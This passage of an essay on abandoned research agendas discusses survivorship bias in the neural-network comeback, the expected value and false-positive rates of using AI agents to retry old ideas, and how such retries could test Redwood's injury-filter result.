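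We know less about what would have happened without the book than the legend suggests. Some researchers might have stayed, and one of them might have made backpropagation popular ten years earlier, but they would still have had to wait for the hardware. Olazaran mainly describes a contest for allies and authority, while Hooker stresses hardware. With only one history to examine, we can't tell how much each factor contributed to the delay.

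### The agendas that stayed dead

Experts once dismissed neural networks, as people defending an abandoned agenda often point out, but they also dismissed nearly all the ideas that never came back. If experts dismissed all of 200 abandoned agendas and 10 later revived, then knowing that experts dismissed one of them leaves its chance of revival at 5%.

People also write more about research agendas that were revived than about those that stayed abandoned. Olazaran chose neural networks partly because a losing side that returns twenty years later is especially interesting to a sociologist. Analogue computers, which represent numbers by continuous voltages, lost ground to digital ones at about the time neural networks fell out of favour. They have had no comparable comeback, and far fewer people cite them as a lesson about giving up too early. Wang and colleagues could count the scientists who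 disappeared from the NIH's records, but nobody keeps such records for abandoned research agendas, so the 5% in the example is only a guess.

The argument for trying again is stronger when people can identify the obstacle that stopped the work and show that it is gone. Neural networks lacked a training method and suitable hardware, and both eventually became available. The argument is plausible for Redwood's injury filter, because its classifier was too small and far more capable models now exist. Outsiders can't make this argument for MIRI's undisclosed research, because they don't know what the obstacle was.

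### Retrying old agendas with AI

AI systems that can run experiments make it cheaper to find out whether an abandoned idea was right. Suppose such an idea has a 5% chance of being right and would be worth 100 units if it were. A retry that costs 10 units loses 5 on average. If AI agents reduce the cost to 1 unit, a retry gains 4 on average, and it becomes reasonable to retry dozens of ideas that no funder would have paid people to revisit.

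The 2026 return to single neurons, which relied on AI agents, is an early example. It reopened a question that most of the field had considered closed, and within weeks an outsider was testing part of the answer. Such quick checks matter as much as the retries.

Easy retries also produce false positives. Suppose 5 of 100 abandoned ideas are right, and a test passes 80% of right ideas and 10% of wrong ones. About 4 right ideas and 9.5 wrong ones will pass, so only about 30% of the ideas that pass are right. A second, independent test of the same quality raises that share to about 77%. Anyone who uses AI to search through old agendas should therefore plan for the second test from the start, and report how many ideas they tried.

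A retry can settle some questions about the past better than others. It can show whether an idea works, and sometimes why it failed. AI agents could make it practical to run the eight versions of Redwood's project needed to test every combination of the three main faults in its classifier. If a larger classifier alone made the filter much harder to fool, Redwood's result would be weak evidence against adversarial training.

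A success in 2026 would not show that the same work could have succeeded in 2021, because researchers retrying it would have better models and years of later research to draw on. The neuron results have this limitation too. Without today's agents, more people working on neurons in 2023 might still have made no progress.

Testing what the original team would have achieved on its next-best project is even harder. Researchers could train an AI system only on material from before the decision, give it the tools of the time, and have it pursue the alternative. Repeating this many times would give a range of results, and might narrow an estimate of 2 to 12 units enough to show whether the alternative would have produced more than the agenda did. The estimate would still depend on how closely the AI system resembled the original team, and it would leave out how colleagues and rivals would have responded.
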